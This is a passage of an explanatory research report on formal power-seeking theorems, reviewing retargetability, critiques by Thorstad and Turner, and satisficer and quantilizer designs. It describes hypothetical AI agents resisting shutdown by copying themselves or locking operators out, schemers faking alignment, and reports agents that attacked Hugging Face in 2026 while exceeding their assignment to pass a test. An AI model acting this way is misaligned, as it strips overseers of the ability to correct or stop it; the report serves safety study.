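Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorem applies to every rule whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the whole set of options unchanged. Examples include agents that maximize utility, agents that minimize it, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of those. The theorem also covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which pick each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility divided by a "temperature", so they usually take the best option but sometimes take a worse one. Quantilizers pick at random from the top fraction q of options drawn from a base distribution, but the proof covers them only when that distribution is uniform, meaning that every option has the same probability.

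The table shows how seven rules behave across the six Pac-Man variants. The Boltzmann-rational agent has a temperature of 1, and the quantilizer has q = ½.

| Rule | Chance of picking the outcome worth 10, 5 and 0 | Variants favouring survival | Variants favouring the ghost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.993, 0.007, almost 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
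| Best of two random draws | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantilizer | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer | ½, ½, 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random choice of outcome | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The counts differ, but the average risk is the same in every row. Suppose a rule picks the outcome worth 10 with probability a, the one worth 5 with probability b, and the one worth 0 with probability c. Across the orbit, the ghost is worth 10 in two variants, 5 in two and 0 in two. The average chance of meeting the ghost is therefore

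(2a + 2b + 2c) / 6 = ⅓,

because a, b and c add up to 1. Any rule that looks only at utilities meets the ghost one time in three, exactly as random choice does.

Averaged over the orbit, choosing more carefully does not make an agent more likely to survive. The maximizer survives in four of the six variants, and the random chooser survives two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Maximizing does make the result more predictable for any given utility function, since the maximizer is certain either to survive or to die. The overall tendency to survive comes from how many outcomes require survival and how many don't, and from the agent's ability to reach all of them.

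The parameter need not involve utilities. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a six-position dial: Pac-Man goes to the ghost at position 1 and survives at the other five. Swapping position 1 with any other position redirects him, so the rule is retargetable even though it assigns no value to outcomes.

A "stubborn" rule that always goes to the ghost, whatever the parameter, is not retargetable, because no swap changes its choice. So the theorem doesn't apply to systems with a built-in bias towards particular outcomes that the parameter can't override. Such a bias may be dangerous, as it is here, or harmless, as in a rule that always lets people switch it off.

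### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

Random choice in the table means picking a final outcome at random and then competently bringing it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, not to turning the steering wheel at random, which would soon take the car off the road. A driver with a random destination will stay on the road and probably buy fuel, because most destinations require both.

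The theorem applies to actions as well as outcomes, and the two applications can lead to opposite predictions. Turner and Tadepalli show this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. At the start, the player stands at the top of a ladder and can jump or move up, down, left or right. Suppose any first move other than down kills the player.

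Suppose the agent assigns a reward to each of the five actions and picks the action with the highest. We can swap the reward for going down with that of any of the other four actions, so this decision rule is four-fold retargetable away from going down. The agent therefore picks another action, and dies, in at least four times as many variants as it goes down. If the agent instead assigns rewards to final outcomes and can choose actions that reach them, it goes down and survives for most reward functions, because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond the ladder.

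The agent need not know the rewards in advance. Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a learner that tries the five actions over T rounds, exploring with probability ε in each round, and then sticks with the action that did best. If one action is better than all the others, the learner settles on it with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ, which is more than 99 per cent when ε = 0.2 and T = 100. This learner is therefore also four-fold retargetable, but still only over actions.

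Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful. An AI that responds only to instructions about its next movement could not be used to get a power station built. Retargetability over final outcomes requires the system to reach whichever outcome its parameter favours, whatever intermediate steps that takes. This is the theorem's version of the steering condition, and it is close to what this report calls outcome-steering. The theorem requires the system to be able to reach the outcomes in B, but not to be an explicit maximizer.

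A system can steer without being retargetable if it skillfully pursues a single fixed outcome. A thermostat is retargetable, but only among temperatures, and no setting makes it stop someone from unplugging it. To predict power-seeking from the theorem, we have to check that the system can be retargeted toward outcomes that require power.

For a trained system, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. Training turns the developer's reward function into a policy, which might be a planner or a heuristic policy that nobody can redirect afterwards. Shah's tic-tac-toe table cannot be redirected once it is complete, but the process that filled it in could have produced a table for the reversed game. The theorem can therefore apply to neural networks even if they are collections of heuristics. Whether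 real training is retargetable in the required way is an empirical question.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also explore this in Montezuma's Revenge, asking whether an agent will leave the first room of the temple within 1,000 steps. They first consider an agent that knows how to reach every possible screen and whose reward depends only on the final one. Far more final screens are possible if the agent leaves, because it can be in other rooms, carry other items and have other scores. If leaving allows 50 times as many final screens as staying, then for each reward function, at least 50 times as many variants will favour leaving as favour staying.

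An agent might also leave the room, come back, and finish on a screen that it could have reached without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli therefore count a screen as "outside" only if the agent must leave the room to reach it. This method misses agents that leave and return, so it can only underestimate how often agents leave.

A more natural reward function awards fixed points for each key, sword, torch or amulet that the agent holds at the end, rather than giving each screen its own arbitrary number. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. We can swap the key's points with those of any of the other three items, which makes a maximizer three-fold retargetable away from the first room.

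A real learning algorithm has to discover these possibilities by playing. DQN, which DeepMind researchers described in 2015, learned many Atari games but failed at this one. The standard version scored zero, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up even the first key, which the player needs to leave the first room. If an agent never sees a sword, the points for swords cannot affect what it learns. DQN explores too little for any choice of item rewards to get it out of the first room, so it is not retargetable away from that room. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from a published score and did not test it by training DQN on different rewards.

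Next they imagine an algorithm that can also explore three rooms to the right, where there is a sword. Suppose that each item is worth a different positive number of points. If the algorithm produces an agent that takes the key and stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their points would send the agent to get the sword, so this algorithm is retargetable. The example is somewhat artificial, because an agent that can reach the sword can also take the key, and both items together earn more than either alone. The agent should therefore leave the first room regardless of which item is worth more. The swap changes its behavior only if the algorithm produces agents that take just one item.

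For a starker comparison, suppose the agent gets one point for being in its starting position and nothing for anything else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we move the point to the end of the game, an algorithm that explores poorly will never find it, but one that explores well enough will learn to play the whole game. Turner and Tadepalli think Go-Explore, which solved Montezuma's Revenge in 2021, is highly retargetable because it explores well, though they did not test this either.

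From these examples they speculate that learning algorithms generally become more retargetable as they improve. People value an algorithm partly because it can train an agent to do whatever they reward, and such an algorithm can also train agents to pursue goals that require power. The idea is plausible for algorithms that learn from a reward, since one that could learn only one task would be of little use. But the theorem doesn't prove it, and getting better at exploring a video game is only one kind of improvement.

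Turner and Tadepalli go a step further in what they label "speculation". A very capable trained agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and different reward functions may give it different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. If so, the theorem would lead us to expect advanced training to produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. They also speculate that agents whose goals conflict with human values would take power from humanity. They exclude systems that are not retargetable, or are retargetable only over actions, and they see no cause for concern when an AI's goals match human interests. For instance, they would want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation.

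"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022) held that training an agent on a task was safe because agents of that time, though they had an incentive to resist being shut down, could not learn the long series of actions needed to do so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could carry out much longer series of actions, and they took some that their developers had tried to prevent, but they did so to pass a test rather than to stay in operation.

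## From counting possible goals to predicting trained systems

Suppose a training process is nine-fold retargetable from accepting shutdown to avoiding it. The retargetability theorem then guarantees that, in every orbit, at least nine times as many parameter settings favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. If all the settings in an orbit are equally likely, an AI produced by this process has at least a 90 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown. But we can't assume they are, because developers don't choose reward functions at random.

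### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs a weighted sum:

P(AI avoids shutdown) = Σ P(θ) × P(AI avoids shutdown | θ),

where θ runs over the reward functions that developers might use. The theorem supplies no weights P(θ). Imagine an orbit of ten reward functions, nine of which produce an AI that avoids shutdown. If developers pick one at random, the risk is 90 per cent. If they can usually recognize the exception and pick it 99 times out of 100, the risk is 1 per cent. The count is nine to one in both cases.

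The other factor is also hard to determine. Two networks trained with the same reward can learn different policies. A network that scores well may have learned any of several goals, as the experiments with coins and keys showed, or no goal at all. We would also need to know what situations the AI will meet after training, and whether avoiding shutdown in them would harm anyone.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls part of this problem "designer neutrality". He argues that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about an AI's designers can show at most that they should use some judgment. Choosing a good reward function may well be difficult, but showing this requires a separate argument.

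### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes three objections to the 2021 theorem about optimal agents. He sets aside whether AI systems are maximizers, so his objections apply even if they are.

Thorstad begins by separating three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

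Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. An AI trying to take over would resist being switched off, but so might an AI with no such aim. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this in their paper.

He considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as possible. But disempowering people might also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to say that the theorem is already about power. But power in the theorem means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might want that ability to benefit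 humanity or save the whales.

The objection is sound, and Turner and colleagues had admitted that they didn't know when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others. But an AI that nobody can switch off would be a serious problem even if it had no interest in ruling anyone, so a forecast of shutdown avoidance would be valuable if we had one.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection uses an environment from the 2021 paper. The agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can't return to the start after entering. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of the two further states or move between them, while in the left room it can stay in only one. Since shutting down leaves the agent in a single state forever, most reward functions favour entering a room.

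Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem now favours Dreamland. In a simplified version, suppose the agent can settle in any of three states in the rooms or 97 in Dreamland, and that all the rewards differ. The best state is then in Dreamland for 97 per cent of the ways to assign those rewards to the states.

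This leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the threat by telling their AI about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value all of Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply. But if an agent treats Dreamland much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

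The first reply is less damaging than it looks. An AI that left for Dreamland at the first opportunity would be useless, so its developers would train it to prefer staying in the world. The second reply identifies a real weakness, because the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Turner and Tadepalli partly avoided this in Montezuma's Revenge by attaching rewards to items, such as keys and swords, instead of individual screens. If an AI cares only about features that all of Dreamland's states share, adding more of these states makes no difference. But then we have to know which features a trained AI could come to care about, and we can't learn that from theorems about permutations.

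### Permuted values

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can learn little about its behaviour from how it would act on permuted values. He returns to the two-room environment and gives shutdown a value of 3. The two further states on the left are worth 2 each, the two on the right are worth 1 each, and the start and the entrances are worth nothing. The table shows what a patient agent does with these values and with two variants of them.

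| Values | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | go right |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | go left |

There are 1,680 ways to distribute these eight values among the eight states. For an agent that maximizes its average reward per step, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them, ties for best in 149, and is worse than one of the rooms in the other 1,210. But the agent with the original values shuts down every time.

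The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values. Thorstad doubts this, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of possible orderings in which a crime comes out best from one of two to 18 of 24, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

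He thinks a superintelligent AI would not need to learn morality anywhere near perfectly to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. To support his claim that AI systems already understand such things, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

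The old lady example works because we know a lot about how people acquire their values. We know much less about AI systems, so the example shows that counting possible goals does not give us a probability, but not that the probability is low. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence about how AI systems will act, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so knowing that they were exceeding their assignment. Their behaviour still fell far short of the lasting bid for power that Thorstad asks about.

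### What carries over to the later theorem

All three objections also apply in some form to Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem. Thorstad (2024) makes the first one against it, because the theorem also concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli warned about agents that seek power over humans, but their theorem doesn't establish that training will produce such agents.

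The Dreamland example also applies to the later theorem because that theorem, too, compares sets of outcomes. If Dreamland contains enough outcomes, the theorem favours it for every rule that depends only on expected utilities.

The objection about permuted values loses some force against the later theorem, where the permuted parameter may be the reward function that developers use in training. In that case, asking what a different reward function would have produced is a practical question, because developers could have used one. But Thorstad is still right that the answer doesn't tell us which reward function they will use.

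His 2024 paper also describes a "wise fool" problem, which applies better to the earlier theorem than to the 2022 one. He objects that the models treat AI as clever enough to defeat humanity but describe its mind with simple reinforcement learning. The 2022 theorem puts no limit on how sophisticated the decision procedure is. However, it does not cover moral understanding, and an AI with a fixed aversion to harming people might not be retargetable towards outcomes that require harming them.

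### Turner's reservations

Turner had doubts of his own by the time he announced the 2022 paper. He wrote that its results are informative about agents that care about things, meaning agents that decide by looking at, say, how many diamonds each option leads to. But he considered the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided and feared that publishing the results would reinforce them. He also said that the 2021 paper had, to a large degree, mistaken reward for what a trained agent aims for. He thought the 2022 paper made this mistake to a lesser degree and had some chance of applying to realistic agents.

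The mistake is about what reward does in training. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, explains that in most modern methods, reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters. If a robot gets a reward after tidying a room, training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The robot may come to want tidy rooms, or reward, or nothing. So a theorem about agents that are optimal for a reward function does not directly describe agents trained with that function.

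The post mainly targets a different counting argument, about "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. A schemer can have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well in training, so there seem to be more possible schemers than honest AIs, and training seems likely to produce a schemer. Turner replies with an argument from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope.

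In one example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the 992 solved problems can give any of these sums as its answer to each remaining problem, so almost all such functions get nearly every new problem wrong. If training picked among them at random, the network would have practically no chance of learning to add. Networks do learn to add, because training favours some functions over others. Counting all the functions equally ignores this.

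Turner thinks a sound version of the argument would have to estimate how much of a network's parameter space produces schemers. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the counting argument, replied that he had always meant to count parameter settings, not functions. Turner doubted that anyone understands parameter space well enough to make that estimate.

In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names his two papers on power-seeking. He also writes that the idea of AIs as reward maximizers led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems. He doesn't explain there how the objection to counting schemers applies to power-seeking, and one commenter asked about this. The theorems count reward functions or goals, while the argument about schemers counts the networks that training might produce, so the objection doesn't make the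 theorems false. But it does undermine the inference a forecast needs, from what most goals would lead to, to what a trained system will probably do.

Turner says he is not arguing that alignment, getting AI to pursue the aims people intend, will be easy. His claim covers AIs trained to predict text and then adjusted a little using human ratings. He excludes AIs that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, and he worries about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects. A commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks with rewarded outcomes, until it learns to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Someone, apparently Turner, agreed that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce agency that is broad in scope, but said it would not obviously lead to disaster.

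Other commenters already doubted in 2024 that the leading models had been only lightly adjusted, since developers had probably rewarded them for results on tasks such as coding. The agents of 2026 are even further from the models Turner had in mind, which nobody had trained to be agents. His optimism about those models therefore does not extend to the 2026 agents, though his objection to counting still applies.

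### Goals compatible with training

One way to improve on counting all possible goals is to discard those that training would have ruled out, as Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to do in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They suppose that an agent learns a reward function during training, which may differ from the one its developers used. The learned function must be "training-compatible", meaning that everything the trained agent does in the states it visited during training is optimal under that function. They then assume that training picks one of the training-compatible functions at random.

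After training, the agent enters a new state where it can shut down or continue. If it shuts down, it goes to a final state, which it visits once. If it continues, it can reach other states, at least some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Rewards are never negative, and the agent has not previously visited the final state or any other state it can now reach.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Because the agent has never been in any of these states, training doesn't restrict the rewards its learned function gives them. We can therefore swap the rewards of two such states, and the function will still be training-compatible.

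Suppose the agent considers shutdown best. It collects the final state's reward once, but it could have collected another state's reward repeatedly. The value of repeated visits depends on V, the expected number of visits with later ones discounted. If V is more than 1 and the agent still prefers shutdown, the final state must have the larger reward. Say the final state is worth 10 and the other state 1, with V = 4. Shutting down gives 10 and carrying on gives 4. After a swap, shutting down gives 1 and carrying on gives 40, so the agent avoids shutdown. (The discount for the first step affects both options equally and drops out.)

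If this works for n different states, the theorem from 2022 applies, and the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, or 90 per cent when n is nine. More patient agents have more such states. If a state takes 30 steps to reach and the agent can then stay there, V is γ²⁹/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. This is about 0.47 when γ is 0.9, which is too low for the state to count, and about 75 when γ is 0.99, which is high enough.

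The result does require a maximizer, at least in behaviour. The agent must act optimally for its learned reward function, though the proof assumes nothing about how it works out what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper, says this approach moves the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training without getting rid of it. That is a little generous, because Krakovna and Kramar still assume optimality too.

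The random choice of goal is the weakest step, and Krakovna and Kramar list it among the assumptions they would like others to relax. Choosing the goal at random amounts to assuming that training teaches the agent nothing about unfamiliar states. The network that learned to add is a counterexample, since it applied a pattern from 992 problems to millions it had never seen. An AI may similarly carry over what it learned about following instructions, or it may carry over something worse. The theorem also no longer applies if developers include the final state in training, for example by shutting the agent down and rewarding it for cooperating. The model leaves out generalization, so it can't be used to predict whether the agent would then cooperate with other kinds of shutdown.

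*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think that training might reinforce bad goals. An AI with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to seek them. But an AI with the intended goals could earn the same rewards by behaving the same way. The argument explains how bad goals could survive training, but we would need more evidence to say that they are more likely than good ones.

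### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* instead works out exactly what random goals would imply. Its imagined agent, Sia, has randomly selected desires and follows standard expected utility theory, so the argument requires a maximizer. The argument also assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other.

A simple case shows her bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose X for certain, Y for certain, or a coin toss between Z and W, and we draw her utility for each outcome at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is seldom very high, so it is her best option with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent each for X and Y.

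A second bias is towards preserving her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges the general idea behind this bias by arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If one action leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three, three of the four possible plans begin with the second action. But plans with more steps can leave more to chance, which counts against them. In a discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a decision a commenter had described.

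These biases are much weaker than a drive to take over the world. Keeping options open may sometimes mean leaving people in charge, as Thorstad pointed out. But the independence assumption is as questionable as the earlier assumption that goals are chosen at random. An agent that likes a world with a thousand diamonds will probably also like one with a thousand and one, and resources could be very useful to an agent with desires structured this way. When people objected to how Gallow sampled desires, he asked which probability distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question, and answering it for a real AI would require evidence about how its training forms goals.

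### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution over utility functions. He assumes that it favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utility functions, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that the agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events, and that it maximizes expected utility. He calls the last assumption substantive and is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it.

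Power here has a slightly different meaning than in Turner's theorems. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the first position, because it may prefer one of the extra lotteries and can ignore them if it doesn't. Survival is roughly an example. A dead agent can no longer influence events, while a living agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing and also has other options.

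In a stronger case, the position with more power extends the range of available lotteries in every direction. The agent can take whatever lottery it would have chosen in the weaker position and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes therefore chooses the position with more power. Money, energy and computing power may come close to this case if they help with every goal.

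Most real decisions involve giving something up, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do in such cases. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Without knowing which sort of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent will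 probably choose.

This limits what we can predict in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't control everything. We can predict more confidently if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most maximizers would find that attractive unless they already expected to do well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

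The risk an agent will take to gain power depends heavily on how much it expects to benefit. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.4 if it does nothing, 0.9 if it gains power and 0 if it tries and fails. It will try if the risk of failure is below about 56 per cent. If it instead expected 0.85 from doing nothing, it would try only if the risk were below about 6 per cent. If developers can control an AI's goals, they could therefore make trying to gain power less attractive by giving it goals that it can largely satisfy without doing so.

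Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that they might be averse to seeking power. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from someone else. In his example, each person in a group of friends has complete power over a pizza order because the others would defer to whatever toppings that person chose. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

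Krakovna and Kramar, Gallow and Tarsney all say more about goals than the 2022 theorem does, but they still model agents that maximize. Their proofs therefore don't apply directly to a system that steers reliably without fully maximizing. Such a system might still make the same choice as a maximizer when the gain is large. An agent that can compare a 40 per cent chance of success with a 90 per cent chance doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer to prefer the second. When the gain is small, the system's habits and errors could easily determine its choice, and a forecast would depend on details of its training that none of these models include.

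## Satisficers, quantilizers and other agents that stop short of the best

The agents in these models take the best option by their own standards, even if it is only slightly better than the next. Some researchers have tried to design agents that don't do this, hoping that an AI content with a good result would have little use for extra resources or protection.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) to explain how creatures with limited brains survive. He imagined a simple animal that wanders at random among scattered heaps of food until it sees one, then walks over and eats. As long as food is not too rare, the animal will almost certainly find a meal before it starves, without ever comparing routes or giving them utilities. AI researchers took up the idea because a satisficer, which accepts any option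 above a set threshold, seems to have no reason to turn the planet into factories for a slightly better result.

### Where the threshold falls

Suppose an AI is halfway through a task when its operators ask to switch it off for an inspection. They usually restart it afterwards, so if it complies, it has a 0.95 chance of finishing. If it resists, the chance is 0.99. A maximizer that cares only about finishing will resist. A satisficer's choice depends on the lowest chance of success it accepts.

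| Threshold | Complying (0.95) | Resisting (0.99) | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | acceptable | acceptable | the rule for breaking ties |
| 0.97 | too low | acceptable | the threshold: the AI resists |
| 0.995 | too low | too low | the fallback rule |

At a threshold of 0.90, an AI that picks at random between the two options resists half the time. If there are nine acceptable ways to resist, such as copying itself to another machine or locking the operators out, and one way to comply, it resists nine times out of ten. Turner and Tadepalli's result for satisficers uses a similar count. Simon's animal takes the first acceptable option it finds, and an AI that did the same would comply if it considered ordinary options first. Choosing the least disruptive option would also work, but somebody would have to define "disruptive" and get the AI to follow the definition.

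With a threshold of 0.97, the satisficer does exactly what the maximizer does. With a threshold of 0.995, no option it has found is good enough. It is safe if it reports this and waits for instructions, but it will resist if it falls back on the best option it has found. It would also resist if it lowered its threshold gradually, much as people often lower their standards when nothing satisfactory turns up, because it would reach 0.99 before 0.95. If it kept searching instead, it might find a more drastic plan that reaches 0.995.

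A low threshold does not always prevent resistance either. If the operators start taking longer over their inspections, complying may give only a 0.85 chance of finishing, and then even the AI with a threshold of 0.90 resists. To pick a safe threshold, developers would need to know roughly how likely the AI is to finish under every option, in situations they haven't seen yet.

### A limited goal without limited effort

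Developers might limit the goal, for example by asking for only a million paperclips. Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) why this may not help. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if there are at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them, it may be 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. A second count could raise this to 99.99 per cent. Then it could inspect the counting machines, guard the paperclips against theft, and build more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning. Each step adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI values nothing except the paperclips, it loses nothing by taking another step, so it never has a reason to stop.

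This argument applies to an agent that maximizes the expected value of a bounded goal, but not to a satisficer that accepts any plan with a 99 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips, because the satisficer can stop as soon as it is 99 per cent sure. The argument is also much weaker for a maximizer that puts some value on saving time and materials, because it will stop checking when saving them is worth more to it than another check.

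### Could a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that even a genuine satisficer may not stay one. He considers an agent that can rewrite itself and whose utility is the number of paperclips. It is content with any plan that gives an expected utility of at least 9, for instance a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips. He starts from an inequality:

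E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

A satisficer can increase its expected utility by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is a world where others punish agents for being maximizers. If a satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its threshold, it could work the strategy out itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and then work it out. The second route is simpler if rewriting itself is easy. Armstrong concluded that we should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer, unless its designers have very carefully ruled this out.

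One commenter asked why a satisficer would bother if it already expected to meet its threshold. The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer would be acceptable to it, but many other options would be acceptable too. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not be enough to reach the threshold. A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. Sally knows that, as a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so she expects

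½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and so expect exactly 9. Sally therefore has a reason to rewrite herself before the show begins.

The case depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer, at least in many situations. But another commenter noted that it still differs from a maximizer whenever several strategies pass the threshold, because it then uses a tie-break rule to choose among them. With a threshold of 8.5, for example, Sally could accept the 9 and have no reason to change.

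Someone else questioned what Armstrong meant by a satisficer. His agent puts a ceiling on expected paperclips, so it would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, an expected total of 10. An agent with a ceiling on the paperclips themselves, which counts no more than 9 in any outcome, would reject this gamble and make 9. That sounds much more sensible, but the second agent is a maximizer with a bounded goal, and Bostrom's argument applies to agents of that kind.

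A satisficer that cannot rewrite itself might still build a maximizer to do its work. One commenter thought this a more serious problem than satisficers rewriting themselves. The satisficer may be satisfied once it has its nine paperclips, while the machine it built keeps running unsupervised. Even a machine that isn't a maximizer, such as a self-copying paperclip factory, would be dangerous enough. However, a satisficer has a reason to avoid grand schemes, because they arouse opposition that modest requests usually don't.

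Armstrong's argument is a good reason to check which shortcuts are available to an agent, but it doesn't show that satisficers generally tend to become maximizers. An agent that can meet its threshold by ordinary means will use a shortcut only if its search or tie-break rule favours one.

### Aiming for a target

One of Armstrong's critics proposed an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11. This agent has a reason not to create a maximizer, which would push the expected number above 11. Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have developed similar designs. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, which he wrote with Clément Dumas in 2023, and a project he announced the same year to build "AI that satisfies without overdoing it".

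An ordinary Q-learning agent estimates the total reward that each action will lead to and, once trained, takes the action with the highest estimate. An aspiration-based agent uses similar estimates to hit a target. Suppose a delivery robot aims for an expected 50 parcels, and one route delivers 80 on average and the other 30. It takes the first route with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, because

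0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50.

After each step, the robot sets a new target for the rest of the task so that the expected total stays at 50. It has no incentive to do Bostrom's endless checking, because raising the expected total above 50 would take it off target.

This design can leave open whether the AI resists the interruption described earlier. An AI that aims for exactly a 0.97 chance of finishing can comply half the time and resist half the time. With a target of 0.90, it can comply with probability 0.947 and otherwise abandon the task, or resist with probability 0.909 and otherwise abandon it. Either policy gives a 0.90 chance of finishing. Designers can add a safety rule to select among such policies, for example that the agent should change its surroundings as little as possible. Safety then depends mostly on that rule, and the rule can't help if people ask for a 0.99 chance of success,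 because only resisting every time reaches that target.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, looked for a limit that would hold even if nobody had foreseen what might go wrong. She proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, uses the example of an AI that is meant to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash to illustrate the problem.

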